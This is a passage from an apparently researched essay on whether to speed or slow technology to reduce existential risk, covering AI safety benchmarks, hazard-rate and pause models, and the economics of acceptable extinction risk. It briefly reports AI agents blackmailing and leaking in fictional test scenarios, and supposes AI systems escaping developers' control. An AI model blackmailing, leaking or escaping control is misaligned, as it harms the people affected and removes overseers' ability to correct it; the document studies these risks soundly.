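| Resisting human-written tricks to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, score better on these tests and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

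A high correlation suggests that the property a test measures will improve anyway as models get better, so research aimed at it may add little. It doesn't show that such research would speed up AI. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't make a test a good measure of safety.

In a later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on a wider set of tests and found that tests of the same safety property often ranked the models differently. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to each other, although the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

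For example, in one of the bias questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly.

Some evidence suggests that developers can improve safety separately from capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Models with more general knowledge completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers roughly doubled the number of models, so it may not be real. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety depending on which company had made them. The companies' choices may explain this, but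 so may differences in ability that the knowledge tests missed.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than growth in capability alone would predict. This is more direct evidence that some safety work is distinct from capability work. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found early signs in several tests that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. If those signs hold up, waiting for more capable models won't be enough to make them safe.

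### Better ways to classify

Judging specific applications instead of whole fields would settle some of these disputes. People can oppose a climate technology that one person could deploy alone and still support research on one that needs a fleet of aircraft and international consent. Encryption as a whole is controversial because it protects criminals as well as everyone else, but there is much less controversy about replacing today's encryption with a version that future quantum computers can't break, since this mostly preserves the privacy people already have. This approach fails when the good and bad applications use the same equipment. For example, a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to watch the people who run it.

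Forecasting is harder, and Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development: Speeding up to slow down disasters?* gives examples of how badly it can fail. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

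Sandberg thinks forecasts are more reliable when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. For example, physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than any earlier bomb because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Forecasts are also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, since people can learn from the early versions.

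Nielsen suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help. They seem best suited to questions whose answers will be known within a few years. Few traders would want to tie up their money for decades, and nobody would collect their winnings after a large enough catastrophe.

He also recommends regular reviews by independent people with different backgrounds. The history of AI tests supports repeating such reviews, because what a test measures can change. Ren and colleagues note that some older tests of whether models can handle deliberately difficult examples may once have measured a separate property, but now mostly measure general ability. Regular reviews still don't solve Collingridge's dilemma, because they may reveal a danger only after the technology has become hard to control. By the time chemists raised the alarm about CFCs, a large industry already depended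 on selling them.

### When a rough classification is enough

People can often act without settling every dispute, as when a city installs sprinklers without knowing whether fires are becoming more or less common. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that working out whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage isn't very useful, because the goal is to help defenders either way.

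A rough classification is most reliable when a technology acts directly on the danger and has few other effects. Car seat belts fit this description, but a general-purpose technology like AI doesn't. Nielsen gives safer aircraft and flame-retardant building materials as clear cases. Even the building materials need some care, since asbestos was one of them and it causes cancer.

The worse a mistake would be, the surer people need to be that a technology is protective. Suppose a funder is 80% confident that a project is protective. If the harm from being wrong would equal the benefit from being right, the funder should go ahead. If the harm would be five times the benefit, the expected result is negative, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. A rough judgement is therefore enough for better face masks, where a mistake would probably just waste some money, but not for experiments that make a virus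 more contagious in order to prepare a vaccine.

Sandberg points out that a good protective project may need only one funder, so it can go ahead even if most funders fail to see its value. A harmful project that looks protective may also need only one, so its chance of being funded rises with the number of funders. If ten funders decide independently and each has a 10% chance of being fooled, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pay for it. They can lower that chance by comparing their assessments before anyone commits money.

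## Does faster progress raise or lower the chance of catastrophe?

If sorting technologies into protective and dangerous ones is too hard, people can still choose how fast technology as a whole advances. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, economist Philip Trammell and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster progress across the board usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. By a catastrophe they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. Slower progress seems safer because new inventions have given humanity new ways to destroy itself. Aschenbrenner (2019) wrote an early draft of the paper under the same title while at Columbia University.

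### Adding up the danger

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk, or *X*, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, which is the area under a graph of the hazard rate against time. Each short stretch of time multiplies the chance of survival by a number slightly below one, and the product of all these numbers, e^(−*X*), is the chance that the catastrophe never happens. If *X* is 0.2, the chance of survival is about 82%.

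Long-term survival is possible only if *X* is finite. If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, civilization has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and no chance of lasting forever. If the rate starts at 0.1% but halves every century, *X* is only about 0.14, and the chance of lasting forever is about 87%. So anyone who thinks the present is dangerous and still hopes for a very long future must believe the danger is temporary. Writers on existential risk call a temporary period of danger like this a "time of perils".

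### Time spent at each level of technology

State risk is risk that builds up as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. A world with large nuclear arsenals, for example, runs some risk of accidental war every year until it makes such a war impossible or survivable.

Let *A* be the level of technology and δ(*A*) the hazard rate at that level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the danger level by level instead of year by year:

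*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) × (1/speed) d*A*

Here 1/speed is the number of years the world spends on each unit of technology. Going faster reduces the time spent at each level of technology without changing the hazard rate there. If the hazard rate at some level is 0.5% a year, that level adds 0.2 to *X* when it lasts 40 years and 0.1 when it lasts 20.

Such an acceleration makes the world both reach and leave the next level of technology sooner, but the world would have passed through that level anyway. If that level is more dangerous than the present one, the hazard rate rises sooner, so people who live through the acceleration may think it is making things worse.

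Stopping progress is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924 conditions. The yearly danger may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If the world kept returning to 1924, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

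All this assumes that technology eventually advances past the dangerous levels. If better technology never brings the hazard rate close to zero, a catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that in this case, faster progress can bring the catastrophe sooner.

### Danger from the step itself

Transition risk comes from moving to a new technology and ends once the move is complete. Suppose scientists must run ten experiments to reach a technology, and each experiment has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is about 9.6% whether they take one year or ten, because working twice as fast doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years. The economist Charles Jones has modelled technological progress in this way, as a game of Russian roulette.

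Speed matters if the hazard rate is not proportional to it. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ (zeta). Since the time spent at each level is 1/speed, the level's contribution to *X* is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed cancels out. If ζ is above 1, the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with speed (it is strictly convex), so faster progress increases *X*. This could happen if inspectors have too many laboratories to check, or if developers start the next experiment before they have understood the last one. If ζ is below 1, faster progress reduces *X*, and running experiments together is safer than running them one after another.

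Transition risk also makes stopping look much better. If there is no state risk, stopping completely is the safest choice because it avoids the danger of the remaining experiments.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) became more cautious as they revised their paper. In 2024 they wrote that concern for survival should "typically motivate speeding rather than slowing technological development". In the December 2025 version, they instead describe a growth rate that minimizes risk, which is "typically positive and may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), a commentary in the business newsletter 2PM, quotes their explanation that a convex hazard can make the safest rate finite, though it stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all". The newsletter concludes that people can outrun risk, but if the safest rate is finite, growing faster than that would increase risk.

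### The safest speed in a simple case

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the world has to cover a technological distance *D* before it is safe, and it moves at speed *g*. Each year it faces a state risk of *a*, which doesn't depend on speed, and a transition risk of *b* × *g*². The journey takes *D*/*g* years, so

*X* = (*D*/*g*) × (*a* + *b*·*g*²) = *D* × (*a*/*g* + *b*·*g*)

Increasing the speed *g* lowers *a*/*g* and raises *b*·*g*. *X* is lowest when the two terms are equal, at *g* = √(*a*/*b*). With *a* = 0.002, *b* = 0.0005 and *D* = 100, the safest speed is 2.

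| Speed | Years until safe | Hazard per year | *X* | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.21% | 0.425 | about 35% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.25% | 0.25 | about 22% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.40% | 0.20 | about 18% |
| 4 | 25 | 1.00% | 0.25 | about 22% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 3.40% | 0.425 | about 35% |

The yearly hazard rises with each row of the table, even where the total risk falls. So evidence that faster progress makes this decade more dangerous is not enough to show that it makes catastrophe more likely overall.

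Whether it is better to stop also depends on the time horizon. If progress stops completely, the world faces only the state risk of 0.2% a year, which takes a century to add up to 0.20, the total at the safest speed. Stopping is therefore the better choice for someone who cares only about the next fifty years, but not for someone who cares about the next thousand.

The safest speed depends on the ratio of state risk to transition risk, and nobody has measured that ratio for the real world. If *b* were four times as large, the safest speed would be 1, and a world moving at speed 2 should slow down. People who agree on the mathematics can therefore disagree about whether to accelerate.

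### Why richer societies might buy more safety

None of this explains why the danger should ever end, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason. The economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country gets richer, and later economists suggested the same about pollution. A "Kuznets curve" in existential risk would also rise and then fall, because poor societies accept dangerous technologies when they badly need the income, while rich ones can give up some income for safety without missing it much.

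In the model, the level of technology *A* sets the maximum that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction *x* that they do consume and gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky processes or paying for measures such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is a constant times *A*^α × *x*^β. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if *x* stays the same. But β is larger than α, so a society that held its consumption constant and put every further gain into safety would become safer. If β were not larger, people could survive only by letting their consumption fall towards zero.

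At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rate rises. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to lose, so at some point the planner starts to spend a growing share of income on safety. The hazard rate then falls, but it falls fast enough for long-term survival only if doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to them by more than half. Economists measure how quickly this value drops with a number, γ (gamma), and a drop of more than half means γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from the literature.

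Faster growth then helps by bringing forward the time when people are rich enough to pay for safety. It also makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner a reason to spend more on protecting it today.

In their simulation, the hazard rate is now 0.1% a year and begins to fall about 25 years from now, which gives about a 65% chance of long-term survival. If all technology jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump carried more than about a 1.1% chance of catastrophe, it would lower the chance of survival overall.

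Safety spending can also reduce transition risk. Without it, faster progress lowers total transition risk only if ζ is below 1. With it, the threshold for a brief acceleration rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), because faster progress prompts the planner to take more precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it treats all safety measures like wastewater monitoring for new diseases, which protects against many experiments at once. Some measures have to be duplicated instead, as when ten laboratories working at the same time need ten sets of safety equipment.

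The main weakness of the Kuznets curve is that it assumes a planner, which the world does not have. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, raised this objection to the early draft in a discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the curve from turning down. Companies can have the same problem. In a model of firms racing to build human-level AI, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner but can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market.

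The philosopher David Thorstad had a different objection to the model Aschenbrenner presented in 2020, according to *Summary*, an EA Forum post about his work. He argued that consumption drove the danger in that model, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. The 2024 model addresses this by making technology itself dangerous, but it still depends on somebody choosing safety.

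*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that data are consistent with the idea that societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth. However, spending on ordinary safety may be a poor guide to spending on preventing extinction. People who buy a safer car get the benefit themselves, while a country that prevents a global catastrophe pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much higher, because it should include the income that people give up through regulation and the work that also protects against smaller disasters.

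### Drawing more balls at once

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, reaches a similar conclusion using Bostrom's urn of inventions. In his version, one invention can change how dangerous another is, so even a black ball is harmless if its antidote has already been invented.

He argues first for wide progress, in which many people invent many things at once. Imagine an urn with one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black one comes out first half the time. If they draw both together, they are never without protection. The effect is weaker in a larger urn. With ten balls, one of them black and one of them its antidote, the chance that the black ball comes out before the antidote is:

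| Balls per draw | Chance that the danger comes first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 0% |

In terms of transition risk, this is a case where ζ is below 1, because inventions are safer together than in sequence.

Tabarrok argues that faster progress can shorten the period in which civilization is vulnerable. If civilization can survive for a while after discovering a technology that threatens to destroy it, faster progress brings the remedy sooner. He points out that acceleration also changes when technologies arrive relative to one another, because it brings distant technologies forward by more years than near ones. For instance, if small groups could alter a planet's atmosphere before people had settled other planets, faster progress would shorten the time when everyone depended on a single planet.

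The argument depends on every danger having an antidote. Tabarrok thinks this is almost certain, because technology is so powerful and versatile and because useful inventions vastly outnumber any disastrous ones, he guesses by at least 500 million to one. He also lists several possible antidotes to the same threat, such as vaccines, better protective equipment and stronger immune systems against bioterrorism.

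But many good inventions may include none that stops a particular danger. Better phones and medicines would do nothing against an organism that kills forests, and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria found no defence for wild plants and animals. One danger without a defence is enough to reverse the argument, because faster progress would then bring it sooner.

A defence also has to be produced and distributed after it is invented. An attacker may need to make a pathogen only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. If factories and health services don't speed up along with the laboratories, the window can't become shorter than the time production and distribution take. Suppose they take two years, and the defence is invented eight years after the weapon. Doubling the speed of research cuts the gap between the inventions to four years, but the window falls only from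 ten years to six. A tenfold increase still leaves a window of almost three years.

Tabarrok accepts that slowing down could help if it let people choose better which balls to draw, but he doubts that governments would choose well. He also opposes the global surveillance that Bostrom considers. His model assumes random drawing, so it is most persuasive when people are least able to foresee which technologies are dangerous. People who can recognise a danger in advance, as the mirror-life scientists believe they did, have no reason to draw at random.

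### Speeding up everything and speeding up AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies only to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may well reduce risk more than speeding or slowing all research. So their result doesn't conflict with differential technological development, which changes how fast some technologies advance relative to others.

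Developing AI faster reduces risk if the danger comes from waiting between steps. If the danger comes from the steps themselves, going faster is no safer and may be more dangerous. Some readers of the 2024 paper have missed this distinction. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, used the paper to argue that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". It reasoned that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to AI's risks.

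Speeding up AI alone also isn't a balanced acceleration, because courts, treaties and hospital construction stay at their old speed. A defender of fast AI could answer that AI is unusual because it speeds up other research, including research on defences. That would make the acceleration more balanced if the defensive uses arrived early enough and people could put them into practice. The step to much more powerful AI would still be risky.

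Building a new AI system could well be the larger part of the danger, because the system might escape its developers' control soon afterwards. The chance of this might depend mainly on how well they prepared. But AI also creates state risk, since criminals can misuse an existing model every day that it is available. People who want to slow AI tend to emphasise the transition to new systems, while people who want to speed it up tend to emphasise the nuclear weapons and natural diseases that threaten the world in the meantime. Much of this disagreement could remain even if both sides accepted the same model of the risks, because they could put different numbers into it.

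### When safety rules keep their own pace

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, dividing the hazard rate at time *t* by (1 + *t*)². Technology multiplies the hazard rate by (1 + *t*)^*k*, where a higher *k* means faster progress. For *k* below 1, cumulative risk *X* is 1/(1 − *k*). With no progress (*k* = 0), *X* is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. With *k* = 0.5, *X* is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. Once *k* reaches 1, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

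The results differ because safety here improves at the same pace however fast technology advances, so slower technological progress gives safety time to catch up. In the Kuznets model, the planner reacts to new technology at once, so faster technological progress also brings faster safety improvements.

Real policy lies somewhere in between. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. He writes that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Few legislatures pass and enforce a major law in much less than four years.

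Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology reduces cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. A five-year delay in passing a law hardly matters over centuries, but if the most dangerous part of AI development lasts only two or three years, the delay covers all of it.

### Does safety work need calendar time?

More money and more computers can speed up some safety work, but not all of it. If a drug causes a side effect after five years, doctors have to wait five years to see it, however many patients take the drug. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which requires people to use a technology on a larger scale, from learning by waiting, which only requires time. Waiting delays the technology's benefits, but using it more widely may do irreversible damage.

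One proposal is an adaptive speed limit. A regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. In the model behind this proposal, the cap gives society the best worst-case outcome, whatever the company privately learns and however much its interests differ from society's within the range considered. The cap can be high when the evidence is reassuring, so the result doesn't imply that development should always be slow. The result depends on scaling being irreversible and the regulator being able to enforce the cap.

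Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a pause in AI development lowers the total risk. A month's pause has a cost, which is the state risk of the AI systems that already exist. It also has a benefit, which is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, multiplied by all the danger still ahead. The pause is worth it if

(share removed per month) × (danger still ahead) > (hazard per month of standing still)

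In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a 65% chance of survival means that the danger still ahead is about 0.43, while standing still for a year adds about 0.001. By the same condition, a year's pause in dangerous technologies would offset its own risk if safety work during that year removed a quarter of one percent of the later danger. That seems a low bar. But a pause that stops all research also stops safety work, so the benefit is zero, which is why a general slowdown looks so bad in their model. The value of a pause therefore depends mostly on whether people can continue safety work while dangerous work is paused.

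Gan applies the condition to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan assumes that half the danger is state risk and half is transition risk.

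If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down raises the chance of catastrophe, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument implies. Restricting the computing power for AI research so that the 18 months become 30 raises it by 5.4 percentage points. If each month of safety research at its usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, a one-year pause at the start greatly lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the developers also move their research computers to safety work during the pause, the chance falls from 75% to 15%.

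These figures illustrate the scenario's assumptions. Gan chose the 8.3% to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40%, and nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. Many people think 75% is far too high. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate is between 5 and 10%.

The effect of a pause also depends on its timing. Early in the scenario, the existing AI is fairly harmless and almost all the danger lies ahead, so waiting adds little risk. After about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research increases the total risk, because a very dangerous system is already running while the developers wait. However, stronger AI may be better at safety research, which is a reason not to pause too early. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what people learn at the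 start no longer applies by the end, the best time to begin a year's pause is just after month 9.

Progress can also be faster after a pause if companies keep building data centres while they wait. In Gan's scenario this catch-up helps, because developers pass more quickly through the most dangerous levels. Even when safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points. But that calculation assumes transition risk is proportional to speed. If it rises more steeply, the rush after the pause could add more risk than the pause removed.

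## How much risk is faster progress worth?

Two people can agree on how dangerous faster progress is and still disagree about whether it is worth the risk, because they value its benefits differently. Researchers who have tried to calculate an acceptable risk of extinction have reached answers from almost zero to 97%. The answers depend mainly on the researchers' choices about whose lives count and how much extra income is worth compared with extra years of life.

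### If future people count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, points out that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay means that a huge number of good lives are never lived. Bostrom still concludes that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should maximise the chance that this future ever happens, and worry much less about when it starts.

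Suppose the good future would last a billion years, with each year equally valuable. A ten-year delay would then lose one hundred-millionth of its value. Adding one percentage point to the risk of losing that future entirely would reduce its expected value by a hundredth, as much as a delay of ten million years. On this view, arriving a few decades sooner is worth almost no added risk. Speed can still matter if waiting is dangerous, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of cumulative risk, but then its value comes from reducing risk.

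In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research group Forethought, Toby Ord asks a more basic question, which is whether moving all progress, including moral and political progress, ahead by one year would do lasting good. His answer depends on what eventually ends humanity. In the following invented example, quality of life starts at 1 and rises by one point a year, and humanity would normally end after ten years.

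| Case | Quality of life, year by year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3 … 10 | 55 |
| One year ahead, same end date | 2, 3, 4 … 11 | 65 |
| One year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 2, 3, 4 … 10 | 54 |

If an asteroid or the dying sun ends humanity, the date doesn't depend on progress, so advancing progress by a year replaces a poor early year with a rich late one. If humanity ends because somebody invents a sufficiently terrible weapon, advancing progress also brings that invention forward by a year, and people lose the early year without gaining a later one. Ord compares this loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

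He doesn't say which ending is more likely, but he argues that the historical evidence that progress has made lives longer and richer can't settle the matter. He adds that if advancing everything is harmful but advancing some parts is good, advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. That would be a reason to favour moral and institutional progress, and perhaps to delay some science and technology.

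### How much is extra income worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. In its simple model, a planner has an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner chooses how many years to run it. Growth then stops, and if humanity has survived, people keep the income they have reached.

The planner should keep going as long as

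(yearly risk) × (value of a year of life) < (yearly growth)

Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that a year of life is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. At first, the 1% yearly risk from running the AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain. But as people get richer, they have more to lose and need extra money less. The planner stops running the AI when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

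How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

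If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost starts at 12%, and the planner should never turn the AI on, whatever γ is. Nobody can measure this risk, and Jones says he made both figures up. But when γ is 1, doubling it changes the best policy from running the AI for forty years to never running it.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. If the gamble succeeds, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. AI may also double people's lifespans. The largest risk the planner should accept is:

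| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite income | Infinite income and doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite income is hardly better than fast growth, because there is a ceiling on how much good money can do. This ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life. Jones says longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change life expectancy. So in his model, the prospect of cures justifies far more risk than the prospect of wealth.

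Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only infinite income, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, partly because births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example where the population levels off, Jones gets 50%, which is still very high but shows how much the 91% depends on endless population growth.

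Jones leaves out safety research, and he notes that it may be best to wait until research has made AI safer. "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk" (Houlden, 2024) added the option of a pause to Jones's model. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they should accept less risk than Jones's tables allow.

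### Why a similar model gives 0.28%

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use a similar approach in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reach a much stricter conclusion. They assume AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, γ is 1.5, and people discount future well-being by 3% a year. Under these assumptions, the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. At γ = 1 the limit is 45%, and at γ = 2 it is about 0.001%.

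The gap between Growiec and Prettner's 0.001% and Jones's 4.9%, both at γ = 2, comes mostly from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive. Their results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum, apparently a yearly income in dollars divided by a minimum of one dollar. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, while Jones uses six. If Growiec and Prettner used six and kept their other assumptions, the acceptable risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%.

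So the 0.28% is probably far stricter than the trade-offs people make between money and their own safety. It could still be reasonable for someone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than the same number of separate deaths.

Their case for higher safety spending is more robust. Even at γ = 1, where the planner is fairly tolerant of risk, it would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of extinction fifty years later. Actual spending is a tiny fraction of that, so the conclusion would hold even if their estimate of the value of life were far off. They also expect a few political leaders and company heads, rather than a planner, to make the decision, and think these people are unusually willing to gamble.

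### Science and engineered pandemics

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether philanthropists should speed up science, given that it may help terrorists engineer viruses. He estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

If engineered viruses can't end civilization, the case for faster science is strong. The benefits outweigh the harm unless new biological dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people each year, or around 12 million at today's population. Clancy takes his forecasts from a tournament with 170 participants, half of them experts on the risks and half "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Both groups' forecasts imply far fewer than 12 million deaths a year.

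The answer is much less clear once Clancy includes the end of civilization. The experts' estimate of the yearly extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, if the experts are right, faster science is a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present-day well-being. That threshold rises to very roughly 14,000 years under the superforecasters' estimate.

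Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates. But 14,000 years is very short compared with the billions of years in *Astronomical Waste*, so someone who accepts Bostrom's 2003 argument should hesitate to speed up this research even if the lower forecast is right. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their grandchildren can support faster science if the superforecasters are right, and perhaps even if the experts are.

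### If only people now alive count

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026) worked out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* what follows from a person-affecting view, in which only existing people count. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because the patient will die without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

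His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, people stop ageing and keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

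This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would extend the average remaining life to 1,400 years. If it extended the average only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%. The 97% is the risk at which people should be indifferent between launching immediately and never launching. It is not an estimate of the actual danger, and it doesn't show that launching at a 97% risk, or even at 30%, is better than waiting for a safer system.

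Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying of other causes. With a starting risk of 50%, his formula gives:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest waits occur when research moves at an intermediate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths, and if it is very fast, the research is finished after a short wait. In the second row, waiting one more year after the launch date would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die in that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch.

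That death rate is too high for short waits. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people with 40 years left on average face the same risk of death every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive are not yet old. With 0.8% in the formula, the best wait in the second row is nearly 20 years, and the risk at launch is about 6%. The true answer probably lies between the two results, since today's population would die faster as it aged, but a more realistic death rate still makes the best wait considerably longer.

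Bostrom also finds that discounting the future usually lengthens the wait, while a better quality of life after the launch shortens it. Aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens it too. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. A medical breakthrough could matter more than any of these. If people knew that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer AI and face less mortality than they would in ten years at today's rates.

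### Moving fast, then pausing

The best time for safety research may be just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and before they release it. Researchers could then test the AGI itself and use it to help with their work, whereas until then they can only study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Bostrom expects safety research to progress very fast for weeks or months, then fast for about another year, and then with diminishing returns.

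He therefore recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, hurrying the earlier stage is worthwhile because the productive period then starts sooner. A good policy would also respond to evidence, launching earlier if the system keeps passing safety tests and later if it keeps failing. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

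The strategy depends on developers keeping a finished system contained while they study it. Otherwise a late pause can add to total risk, as in Gan's scenario. Bostrom considers that the world may become more dangerous around the time AGI appears, and he concludes that the pause should then be shorter. But if a system can escape or be stolen before its release, the months just before deployment are also dangerous, and hurrying towards them is a much worse idea.

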